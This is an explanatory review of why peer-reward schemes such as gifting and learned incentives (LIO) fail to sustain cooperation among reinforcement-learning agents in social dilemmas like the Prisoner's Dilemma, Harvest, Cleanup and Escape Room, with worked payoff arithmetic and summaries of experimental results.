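# Why peer rewards and inequity aversion fail to hold cooperation among learning agents

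## What are these schemes, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict, agents that each learn only from their own environment reward, the reward the game itself gives, tend to end up defecting against one another. Peer rewarding and inequity aversion are two families of methods that address this problem by changing the reward agents learn from. Under peer rewarding, agents reward or penalize each other. Under inequity aversion, an agent's own reward falls when payoffs are unequal.

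An agent observes part of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Most agents in this literature learn by policy gradient. The agent plays for a while, compares the return that followed each action with an estimate of the usual return, and makes the actions that did better than usual slightly more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version that limits how much one update can change the policy, is common in recent work.

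An independent learner does all this using only its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, described this assumption as "a particular kind of bounded rationality", since the agents do not reason about one another's learning. Each learner's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too.

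### Greed, fear and the drift to defection

The standard small model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and the payoffs to one of them are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 2 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 1 |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S the sucker's payoff, T the temptation to defect and P the punishment for mutual defection. Leibo and colleagues define a two-player game as a social dilemma when mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S), but players still have a motive to defect. That motive can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one (T > R), or fear, when defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one (P > S). Baumann, Graepel and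 Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, measure greed as T − R and fear as P − S. Both equal 1 in the table above.

Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 2q on average and defecting earns 1 + 2q. In general terms, a switch from defecting to cooperating changes a player's payoff by

q(R − T) + (1 − q)(S − P),

which is greed weighted by how often the partner cooperates, plus fear weighted by how often it defects, both with a minus sign. With these payoffs the sum is −q − (1 − q) = −1, whatever q is. A more cooperative partner does nothing to make cooperation more attractive.

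If an agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is 1 + 2q − p and its partner's is 1 + 2p − q. Cooperating therefore lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, for a combined gain of 1. But an independent learner follows the gradient of its own payoff, which includes the loss of 1 but not the partner's gain of 2. Both agents lower their probability of cooperating at every step, on average, until they reach mutual defection and earn 1 each instead of 2.

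If the agents use a softmax to turn parameters into probabilities, as is usual, p falls at a rate of 2αp²(1 − p)², where α is the step size. The rate is 0.125α at p = 0.5 but about 0.0002α at p = 0.99, more than six hundred times slower. A pair of agents that starts close to full cooperation can therefore look stable for a long stretch of training and then drop quickly, so a long plateau on a training curve is weak evidence that cooperation is stable.

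*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves the corresponding result for whole populations, in a family of games that includes this one. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating and no memory. The population converges to pure defection from any initial distribution of strategies, whether agents keep the same partner throughout an episode or switch after every round. This can change if pairs stay together only after both have cooperated, because cooperating then leads to better partners later. In two-round episodes, however, that requires the benefit to the partner times the variance of cooperation rates to exceed twice the cost. With the payoffs above, the product is at most 0.5 and twice the cost is 2, so the condition cannot be met. The requirement is weaker in longer episodes.

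Memory matters more, because agents that meet repeatedly and can react to the partner's last move can use strategies like tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) defines a player's degree of reciprocity, r, as its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperates minus its chance of cooperating after its partner defects. An extra unit of cooperation towards such a player still reduces the agent's payoff by 1 but now brings back 2r, so the net effect is −1 + 2r, which is positive whenever r is above one half. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but independent learners may not find it.

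Independent learners have mostly failed to learn to cooperate. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran 50 pairs of independent learners with one round of memory, on payoffs equal to the ones here minus 3. The average reward per step at the end was −1.98, or 1.02 on the scale used here, where mutual defection gives 1. Nine years later, Wolfe and Plotkin found an exception. They simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners on payoffs that match the running example when doubled and raised by 1. With equal learning rates, the population ended in unconditional defection. With learning rates spread between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended in a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, close to the best collective payoff, because the slow learners kept their high reciprocity long enough for the others to adapt to it. Independent learners therefore have a strong tendency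 to drift toward defection, but this depends on conditions that someone designing a population could change.

### Dilemmas that unfold over many steps

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is a single move. Leibo and colleagues objected that in real dilemmas, cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, and each side can partly see what the other is starting to do. They proposed the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma played over many steps, where cooperating and defecting are learned policies. To test whether a game qualifies, researchers collect policies classed as cooperative or defecting, play them against each other, average the returns into a two-by-two table, and check whether the table satisfies the inequalities above.

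A table becomes unwieldy with more than two players, so *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses a Schelling diagram instead. The horizontal axis gives the number of other players who cooperate. One line plots a player's return from cooperating, and a second plots the return from defecting. A higher defection line indicates greed at the right-hand end, where most others cooperate, and fear at the left-hand end, where few do. In the running example, the cooperation line rises from 0 to 2 and the defection line from 1 to 3. The lines are parallel, and choosing to cooperate rather than defect always changes a player's own return by the same −1 as before.

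In other dilemmas the lines cross. The Stag Hunt, with the payoffs Leibo and colleagues give (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0), has fear but no greed, and the change in payoff from cooperating is 2q − 1. Cooperating therefore gives a higher payoff than defecting if the partner cooperates more than half the time. Two independent learners that both start above one half will learn to cooperate, and two that start below it will learn to defect. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting behaviours from which learning ends at that outcome. Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, P = 0, S = 1) has greed without fear, the change is 1 − 2q, and a pair of learners tends to split into one cooperator and one exploiter. For memoryless learners the Prisoner's Dilemma is the hardest of the three, because mutual cooperation has no basin of attraction.

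A larger game's type depends on which policies stand in for cooperation and defection, and researchers choose these policies in different ways. Hughes and colleagues altered the games, for instance by removing some agents' ability to clean. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, used agents trained on the group's total reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) instructed the language model GPT-6-Luna to play a cooperative or a self-interested role. The resulting classifications do not always match. In the apple-harvesting game Commons Harvest, Guo and colleagues found only fear, so an agent does better by cooperating when everyone else does. Willis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found that an agent in that game does better by defecting however many others defect. Under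 the first finding, a scheme only has to get agents past a threshold of cooperation, while under the second it has to reward them permanently.

Playing over many steps adds a difficulty that the two-by-two table doesn't show. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defecting is the best choice in the short run and the harm comes later. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its reward at once, but the loss comes hundreds of steps later, mixed with the effects of everything else in between, so the agent has trouble learning that eating the apple caused it. Independent learners can therefore fail to cooperate even when cooperation would earn each of them more reward.

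### The test games

Four games recur in the experiments.

Cleanup is a public goods game on a grid, with five players in the original version by Hughes and colleagues. Apples grow in a field, and a player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, which slows the apples' growth and stops it past a certain level. Players get no reward for cleaning the river, and they have to leave the apples to do it. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so no player can eat until at least one has cleaned.

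In Harvest, also called Commons Harvest, cooperating means holding back from collecting apples rather than doing work, as in Cleanup. Each apple is again worth 1, and an empty cell regrows one with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby: 5 per cent per step with three or more neighbours, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one, and zero with none, so a patch stripped bare never recovers within the episode. In both games, players can also punish one another with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

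*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduced the Coin Game. Two players, red and blue, move on a five-by-five board where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players average zero points if they both grab every coin they can, but earn a combined 1 point per coin if each takes only their own colour.

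The smallest of the four is the Escape Room, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020). An agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, which opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best joint reward is 9, with 10 going to the agent that leaves and −1 to the one that pulls the lever. The environment reward never makes pulling the lever worthwhile for the agent that does it.

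Independent learners do badly in all of these games, even with current algorithms. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents on individual rewards and, for comparison, on the group's total reward. Mean returns were 0 with individual rewards and 970 with the group's total in Cleanup, 67 and 420 in the open-map version of Harvest, and 39 and 164 in the Coin Game. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) report in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* that plain PPO agents never learn to pull the lever in Escape Room and rarely clean in Cleanup.

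However, environments with the same name can have different rules. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues penalize an agent by 1 for any change of position if too few agents pull the lever. Mohamed and colleagues penalize only pulling the lever, and require half the group, rounded up, to pull it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), each use of the cleaning beam in Cleanup subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, so an agent that cleans loses reward directly instead of only missing a chance to earn it. Map sizes and numbers of players also vary. Scores from different studies of Cleanup are therefore seldom comparable, but the gap between a scheme and independent learners within one study is usually meaningful.

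### The families of remedy

In the running example, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1, and every scheme has to overcome that loss. A reward of more than 1 for each cooperative move would be enough, as would a penalty of more than 1 for each defection. Agents could also bargain, because cooperation raises the partner's payoff by 2, so any transfer between 1 and 2 in return for it leaves both better off. The schemes differ in who sets the size of the incentive, whose reward it comes out of, and whether any reward passes between agents.

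Gifting, which Lupu and Precup proposed in 2020, lets an agent choose to give a reward to another agent as one of its actions. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) distinguishes a zero-sum form, where the giver loses what the recipient gains, from a budget form, where each agent has a fixed allowance per episode to give away.

With learned incentives, each agent has a separate incentive function that learns how much to reward other agents for which actions. Yang and colleagues train this function by working out how a reward changes the recipient's next policy update, and how the updated policy then changes the environment reward of the agent that gave it.

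In peer punishment, by contrast, an agent gives up some of its own payoff to reduce another agent's, and the reduction may be larger or smaller than what the punisher gives up. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that both agents lose payoff and nobody receives it.

In token exchange, agents trade tokens that count as reward, through a short round of requests and replies after each step. MATE, a protocol by Phan and colleagues, gives the tokens a fixed value. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) instead bases the amounts on the differences between the agents' own rewards.

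With reward sharing, agents don't choose when to reward each other. Each agent keeps a fixed fraction of every reward it earns and splits the rest equally among the others. Depending on that fraction, rewards can range from fully individual to fully pooled.

Inequity aversion adds two penalties to an agent's learning signal, one for earning less than others (envy) and one for earning more (guilt), each with its own weight. No reward passes between agents. Hughes and colleagues adapted the idea from a 1999 model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt, and compared running totals of recent rewards because two agents seldom eat an apple in the same step.

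### What "unstable" can mean

Critics of these schemes, and often their inventors, call them unstable, and the word covers four different failures.

An agent that rewards another gives something up immediately but benefits only after the recipient has learned from the reward, often many episodes later. Yang and colleagues raise the possibility that this immediate loss drives a learned incentive function to zero before its effect on others is measurable. Detecting this requires plotting the rewards given, since cooperation may continue for a while after they stop.

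Cooperation may also cycle. Wolfe and Plotkin describe an earlier model by Imhof and Nowak in which strategies spread by imitation, with occasional mutation, and the population keeps moving between cooperative and uncooperative phases. An average over such a run can look like moderate, steady cooperation, and a measurement at the end of training depends on which phase the population is in when training stops.

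A third possibility is that some agents keep cooperating and others exploit them. Exploitation here means gaining from another agent's cooperation, gifts or sanctions without giving up a similar amount of reward. In the running example, a steady cooperator earns 0 against a steady defector, which earns 3. Their total of 3 is halfway between the totals for mutual defection (2) and mutual cooperation (4). Two agents that each cooperate half the time also total 3 on average, so a study that reports only the group's return does not show which case occurred.

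Finally, cooperation may hold under training conditions but break down when those conditions change. Multiplying every payoff in the running example by ten leaves greed and fear in place, and the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But cooperating now means giving up 10, so a fixed gift of 1.5, which used to make up for the loss, is far too small. Altmann and colleagues study changes of this kind, which in practice could come from a faulty sensor or a shift in market demand. Conditions also change when new partners do not follow the scheme.

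All four differ from cooperation that never appeared. Collapse is a lasting fall in cooperation after agents have reached it. If the training curve stays at zero throughout, the agents never learned to cooperate, which has different causes and probably different remedies.

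## Why do agents that can give rewards to each other stop giving?

A gift can change what another agent learns only if it depends on what that agent does. Suppose one player in the running example gives its partner 1.5 every round, whatever the partner does. If the giver cooperates with probability q, the partner earns 2q + 1.5 on average by cooperating and 1 + 2q + 1.5 by defecting, so cooperating still lowers its payoff by 1. The gift also raises the partner's usual return by 1.5, so the partner learns exactly as before, while the giver loses 1.5 every round.

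The agent also learns whether to give. If it makes this decision separately, using a softmax, its probability u of giving an amount g falls at a rate of 2αgu²(1 − u)². This is the formula for the decline of cooperation multiplied by g, so large gifts disappear faster than small ones.

Now suppose the giver pays 1.1, and only in rounds when the partner cooperates. Cooperating changes the partner's payoff by −1 + 1.1 = 0.1, so it is now the partner's best move whatever the giver does. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver, which keeps 0.9 after paying. With the giver's payoff first, the outcomes are these:

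| | Partner defects, no payment | Partner cooperates, giver pays 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Giver defects | 1, 1 | 1.9, 1.1 |
| Giver cooperates | 0, 3 | 0.9, 3.1 |

Both players do better than under mutual defection, even if the giver keeps defecting. If both pay on these terms, both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each earns 2. A payment of 1.1 works slowly, because an agent with an advantage of 0.1 for cooperating learns to cooperate only a tenth as fast as an unpaid agent unlearns it. A payment of 1.5 works five times faster than 1.1 but leaves the giver only 0.5.

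### Paying now and benefiting later

Giving a reward affects only the partner's future behavior. When an agent decides whether to reward its partner for a cooperative move, it has already gained 2 from that move, and giving the reward would subtract 1.1. An algorithm that credits actions with the return from the same episode therefore treats giving as a pure loss. The benefit comes later, when the partner cooperates more often, but the giver's algorithm treats that increase as a change in the environment rather than a result of giving.

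Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the two-agent Escape Room. Suppose one agent sees the other's choice before acting and can send the other a reward of 2. That reward is more than enough to make pulling the lever worthwhile, but the giver may get no feedback within the episode in which it gives the reward, so they did not simply add a "give-reward" action.

Because of the delay, an agent also gains at first when it stops giving rewards. Suppose rewards have brought its partner to cooperate 99% of the time, and the agent then stops giving them. The partner's cooperation declines so slowly that, with a step size of 0.1, it takes about 540 updates to fall to 50%. Throughout that time, the agent earns more than it did while giving. An independent learner that stops by chance will therefore learn to stop for good, long before the loss of cooperation leaves it worse off.

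Agents could commit to payments in advance, so that they could not withhold them later. But *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation mechanisms for language models, cites a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each player commits to its own unilaterally. One reason, judging by the arithmetic above, may be that a player can promise to pay its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. Here that earns it just under 2, about the same as mutual cooperation. If T were 3.5 instead of 3, it would earn nearly 2.5, and each player would prefer to be the only one making such a promise.

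Delay causes trouble even where agents have no conflict of interest. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) puts two agents in a grid world with two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the agent that uses the key first has to drop it for the other. Dropping the key carries no penalty, but the agents see only the nine cells around them, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other agent left it there.

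Every algorithm Malenfant and Richards tried in the basic task won the larger reward less often than agents acting at random, and several almost entirely stopped dropping the key. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key made no difference. Plain policy-gradient agents learned the task once they also received a record of their own last action, though results varied a lot between runs until Malenfant and Richards added a correction term to the learning rule. PPO agents still failed. The agents here give an object rather than a reward, but the experiment separates two problems that gifting combines. An agent can stop helping simply because it never connects helping with a later benefit, and giving away reward also immediately lowers the giver's own.

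### Gifting in Harvest

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) reports the original experiment, in which ten agents had to learn whether to give rewards to each other in a version of Harvest. Each agent had two beams of equal range. One beam tags other agents, which removes them from the game for 25 steps with no reward penalty for either side. The other splits a gift of 1 equally among all agents it reaches. Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the expected return from each action. A DQN agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acts at random, and these agents began training with entirely random actions.

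Lupu and Precup compared a baseline without gifts with three gifting rules:

| Rule | Reward the giver loses | Limit on giving |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 per gift, if another agent is in range | None |
| Fixed budget | None | 40 per episode |
| Replenishable budget | None | 1 for every 2 apples collected |

Gifting faded to almost nothing under all three. Agents with a budget still occasionally chose the action, but only as a way of waiting once the budget was empty. Agents gave up even gifts that didn't reduce their own reward, because giving takes up a step in which the agent could have moved towards an apple, and an agent can't use its gift budget on itself. Lupu and Precup describe the outcome as a best response, because whatever the others give, an agent does better by accepting it and gathering more apples.

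The effect on the apples was less uniform. All four groups performed alike for roughly the first 1,000 episodes. Between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, the baseline and both budget groups stripped the orchard early in each episode and earned very little. The zero-sum group dipped only slightly and reached its best returns around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. All four groups eventually recovered by tagging one another until few enough agents were active for the apples to keep growing. Zero-sum gifting thus spared the agents a long period of depletion, but they did not learn to share the orchard without tagging one another.

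Lupu and Precup attribute much of the benefit to tagging, which they say agents learned as a way to avoid giving. Early in training, zero-sum agents made gifts through random actions, and each gift reduced the giver's reward by 1 if anyone was in range. Tagging whoever stood in front of them prevented this loss, so they learned to aim before they needed to protect the apples. During the depletion period, they fired about a quarter as often as the baseline agents but kept more agents out of play.

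Lupu and Precup tested saved copies of the agents from different points in training with both beams switched off, to look for effects beyond tagging. Every group ended up gathering greedily, and none recovered. The zero-sum agents took longer to become greedy, and between episodes 1,500 and 3,000 they sometimes left isolated apples unpicked. Lupu and Precup believe that gifts had encouraged this restraint during training. They may be right, but the zero-sum agents had also trained with fewer active competitors, which could make restraint worthwhile even without gifts, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

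Drawing on research into reciprocal altruism in animals, Lupu and Precup argue that for giving to last, agents need many chances to reciprocate and some way to identify cheaters, which accept gifts without giving any. Harvest offers plenty of chances, but cheaters are probably hard to identify in this version because all agents look alike and their actions are private. The beam also rewards every agent in range, greedy or not, so its gifts are close to the unconditional ones in the worked example. Lupu and Precup considered giving each agent a visible identity, but objected that agents would then have to learn a separate gifting policy for every other agent. Later designs attach conditions to the gifts. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) says that the contracts in one such method, MOCA, limit gifts to agents that behave in certain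 ways.

### Why gifts help in Stag Hunt

Gifts that die out during training can still affect its outcome. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) studied zero-sum gifts in Stag Hunt games, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Two agents that both hunt get 2 each, and an agent that forages always gets 1. An agent that hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10 in the low-, medium- and high-risk versions of the game. Hunting is the better choice only if the partner hunts more than 75%, 87.5% or about 92% of the time, respectively.

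Each agent decides whether to hunt or forage and, at the same time, whether to give its partner a fixed amount. Wang and colleagues prove that giving is strictly dominated in any one-shot game of this form, because an agent that makes the same move without giving always earns more by exactly the size of the gift. So no pure-strategy equilibrium includes a gift, and the equilibria of the original game are unchanged, although their basins of attraction can change.

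Wang and colleagues trained pairs of DQN agents from 1,024 random starting points, with gifts of 10. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in mutual hunting.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 25.4 | 22.0 |
| Medium risk | 8.6 | 21.4 |
| High risk | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Medium risk, three players | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Medium risk, four players | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0 | 19.7 |

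In two-player games where hunting alone was costly, gifts clearly helped, although about four in five runs still ended in foraging. The gain was smaller with more players, and when the risk was low, gifts made results slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra actions make exploration harder, which would outweigh the benefit of gifts when there is little risk to offset.

They attribute the gains to gifts early in training, which lower the partner's risk and so encourage it to hunt. They also analysed the game with exact policy gradients and found that gifts enlarge the basin of mutual hunting there too. But in that model, receiving a gift can't encourage the recipient to hunt, because the gift adds the same amount to all of the recipient's options and drops out of its gradient, as in the worked example. The effect must therefore come from the giver's own losses.

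To see how, let a be an agent's probability of hunting without giving, b its probability of foraging without giving, G its total probability of giving, and γ the size of the gift. Giving lowers the agent's usual return by γG. Both options without a gift now look better by comparison, and policy gradient strengthens the likelier one more. The agent's preference for hunting over foraging, measured as the difference between the two softmax parameters, gains an extra

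(a − b)γG

on top of what the game's payoffs contribute. The term is positive whenever the agent already hunts more than it forages. Take two agents in the medium-risk game that each hunt 70% of the time. Without gifts they learn to forage, because 70% is below the 87.5% that makes hunting worthwhile. If they also start out giving half the time, the extra term is large enough to carry them past 87.5% before the gifts die out, and from there the game itself favours hunting. Agents that start below one half get pushed the other way, but they were going to forage anyway.

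In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same push doesn't produce lasting cooperation. An agent that starts out mostly cooperating and often giving may cooperate more for a while as it learns to stop giving. But the push shrinks as agents give less, while cooperating still lowers an agent's payoff by 1 at every level of cooperation. In Stag Hunt, a temporary push can get agents over a threshold, after which they learn to cooperate even without gifts. Memoryless learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no such threshold, so they learn to defect once the gifts stop.

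Repeated interaction could keep agents giving if they can observe gifts and respond to them. Wang and colleagues note that repeated games may have new equilibria in which one agent's policy depends on receiving a gift. An agent that withheld a gift would then face consequences within the same episode, when it can still learn from them. But agents would have to find such an equilibrium before they stopped giving.

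### Later tests

Gifting has mostly made no difference in experiments on repeated games with greed. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) tested zero-sum and replenishable-budget gifts with policy-gradient agents, running each method 20 times. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with 150 rounds per episode, where agents could see the previous round's moves, both kinds of gifting ended in mutual defection. In the two-agent Coin Game, gifting agents did no better than agents acting at random, and in the four-agent version they did worse.

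In Harvest with twelve agents, both kinds of gifting did slightly better than independent learning. But returns rose at first and then gradually declined as agents tagged one another to keep the apples for themselves, so gifting did not prevent depletion as it had for Lupu and Precup's agents in 2020. The learning algorithm may explain the difference. If zero-sum gifts helped the 2020 agents mainly because random exploration forced them to give, agents that explore less at random would benefit less from zero-sum gifting.

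*MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) compared final results over eight runs. The table shows the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour for the Coin Game, and the group's total return for Harvest.

| | Coin Game, two agents, reduced rewards | Coin Game, six agents | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gifts | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |
| Zero-sum gifts | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1230 |
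| Budget gifts | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1232 |

An agent that ignores colour would score about 0.50 with two agents and 0.17 with six, so the agents learned almost nothing from gifting about leaving other players' coins alone. The differences in Harvest are well within the margin of error. They don't contradict Lupu and Precup's results, because their groups also ended with similar scores, and a table of final scores would not show a depletion period in the middle of training.

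The most recent test, *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, used Q-learning agents with a simulated quantum circuit in place of the usual neural network. In 15 runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents quickly abandoned zero-sum gifts and settled into mutual defection. Budget gifts lasted longer and were at times accompanied by short periods of cooperation, but also by periods in which one agent exploited the other. Giving was a separate choice that didn't use up a step, so an agent with a budget lost nothing by giving and had little reason to learn to stop. It also had no reason to reward cooperation in particular, and overall performance stayed poor.

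Zero-sum gifts did not help in that study's Stag Hunt, although Wang and colleagues had found gains from them in 2021. But the agents played a low-risk version with gifts of only 1, and Wang and colleagues had also found no benefit at low risk. They had found that gifts must grow with the risk to be useful. In Chicken, agents with zero-sum gifts ended close to the greatest possible inequality, with one exploiting the other.

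## Does learning what to pay for keep the payments going?

Yang and colleagues' 2020 method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), uses learned incentive functions to connect a gift with the recipient's later behaviour, which ordinary learning algorithms never do. LIO trains two separate parts in each agent: a policy, which picks its moves, and an incentive function, a neural network that sets its payments to the others.

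### How a LIO agent learns what to pay for

The incentive function takes the agent's observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and outputs one reward per recipient. Each reward is between zero and a fixed cap, so the function can't penalize. The cap was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup, which is enough to outweigh the loss from cooperating as long as the payoffs stay the same size.

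Training repeats four steps. Here θ stands for the parameters of a recipient's policy and η for those of a giver's incentive function.

1. The agents play an episode. At each step, a recipient's reward is its environment reward plus whatever the others pay it.
2. Each recipient updates its policy on that total: θ̂ = θ + α∇G, where α is the step size and ∇G is the policy-gradient estimate of how its return G changes with θ. Since G includes the payments, the new parameters θ̂ depend on η.
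3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each giver changes η in the direction that increases J(θ̂) − wL(η). J is the giver's environment return in the second episode, L is the discounted sum of the payments it made in the first, and w is a weight on that cost.

Payments affect J only through the recipient's new policy, so the gradient is a product of two factors:

dJ/dη = (dθ̂/dη) · (dJ/dθ̂)

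The giver multiplies the effect of its payments on the recipient's update by the effect of the recipient's new behaviour on the giver's own environment return. With several recipients, the giver calculates this product for each and adds them up.

To calculate the first factor, the giver needs the recipient's parameters and learning rule. In a decentralized version of LIO, the giver instead estimates the recipient's policy from its past actions and simulates the update, but it still needs the recipient's observations and rewards. In a variant that used a single episode for both updates instead of adding a second, the giver earned less and gave more reward than necessary.

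In LIO, payments count against the giver only in its incentive function's objective, not in the reward its policy learns from. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't bear the cost because it doesn't decide what to pay. Each unit paid counts in the objective as a loss of w, which the experimenter chooses. w was 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.0001 in Cleanup and 1 in Escape Room, though in Escape Room the cost part of the objective had its own learning rate, a tenth of the rate for the rest.

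J also excludes the rewards an agent receives from other agents. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), which trains agents to reward each other by a different method, gives a reason for excluding them. When received rewards counted in learning what to give, agents rewarded one another too much regardless of what they observed, and these rewards outweighed the environment reward.

### The proof for the Prisoner's Dilemma

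Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each payoff in their game is 3 lower than in the running example, which leaves greed and fear unchanged. The proof assumes that agents have no memory, that each adjusts its probability of cooperating directly instead of through a softmax, that every gradient is exact, and that payments cost nothing.

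Suppose the giver pays c when its partner cooperates and d when it defects. Cooperating then changes the partner's payoff by c − d − 1, and its probability of cooperating moves from q to

q̂ = q + α(c − d − 1),

leaving out a constant factor for discounting. The partner's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver. A small increase in c therefore raises the giver's next payoff by 2α times that increase, and a small increase in d lowers it by as much. If the incentive function has step size β, every update raises c by 2αβ and lowers d by 2αβ. Eventually c − d exceeds 1, and from then on the partner does better by cooperating, whatever the giver does. The same holds with the roles reversed, so both agents end up cooperating.

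In this calculation, the payments keep growing at the same rate even after the partner has started to cooperate, because the proof includes no cost and treats a payment as equally effective at every level of cooperation. It also ignores the fact that the probability of cooperating must stay between 0 and 1. That probability falls while c − d is below 1. If it reached 0, a slightly larger payment would not change the next update, so the giver would have nothing to learn from. The proof shows that the gradient points towards paying for cooperation, but not whether agents would keep paying if payments cost them something.

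### Results in the three games

In the experiments, agents estimated their gradients from play, and those in the Prisoner's Dilemma also saw the previous round's moves. All the results in this table are from 2020.

| Game | Runs | Result for LIO agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 20 | Combined payoff near 4 per round on the running example's scale, the value of mutual cooperation |
| Escape Room, two agents, one needed at the lever | 20 | Combined return near the best possible, 9 |
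| Escape Room, three agents, two needed at the lever | 20 | Combined return near the best possible, 8 |
| Cleanup, 7×7 map, two agents | 5 | Close to agents trained on the group's total reward |
| Cleanup, 10×10 map, two agents | 5 | Close to agents trained on the group's total reward |

The decentralized version also solved both forms of Escape Room, though more slowly. LIO reached the best return in a five-agent version that required three agents at the lever. In Cleanup, one agent specialized in cleaning while the other gathered almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. When only one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma used LIO, that player defected while rewarding its partner for cooperating.

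Yang and colleagues compared LIO with policy-gradient agents that treated giving as an ordinary action. Some could give a fixed amount, set at 1.1, 1.5 or 2, and others any amount up to the cap. In both cases, the giver lost as much reward as it gave. These agents sometimes solved Escape Room, but results varied widely between runs. Results also varied widely for agents that combined a giving action with LOLA, the algorithm from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, in which an agent chooses its moves partly for their effect on its partner's next update. In Cleanup, actor-critic agents with a giving action learned to clean but then competed for the apples.

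Another comparison supports the view that delay is the main obstacle. In an Escape Room where only one agent could use the door, Yang and colleagues tested a giver that had ordinary giving actions and kept its policy fixed while its partner learned over many episodes. The giver then updated its policy based on how well it did in test episodes at the end. It also raised the combined return, but much more slowly than LIO.

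The Cleanup results are the hardest to interpret. Episodes lasted only 50 steps, agents always faced the same way, and no agent had a punishment beam. *D3C* (2020), a study of agents that learn to mix one another's losses into their own, reports that ordinary actor-critic agents did well on this small map without any payments, contrary to what Yang and colleagues had found. It did not rerun LIO, because giving every agent access to every other agent's policy was impractical in its code. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) found, as Yang and colleagues had, that unpaid agents did badly on the 7×7 map. The disagreement may come from differences between the learning algorithms, but it makes Cleanup weaker evidence for LIO than Escape Room, where unpaid agents failed in all of these studies that tested it.

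### Trouble before and after success

Yang and colleagues found that LIO is sensitive to the cost weight because the cost of paying can drive payments to zero before they have any effect. Without a cost, the incentive function may produce large payments that serve no purpose. They report that weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well, and list a cost that adapts during training as an open problem.

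Other problems appeared after agents had learned to cooperate. Near episode 30,000 on the smaller Cleanup map, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because agents kept trying random actions and were sometimes rewarded for the wrong ones.

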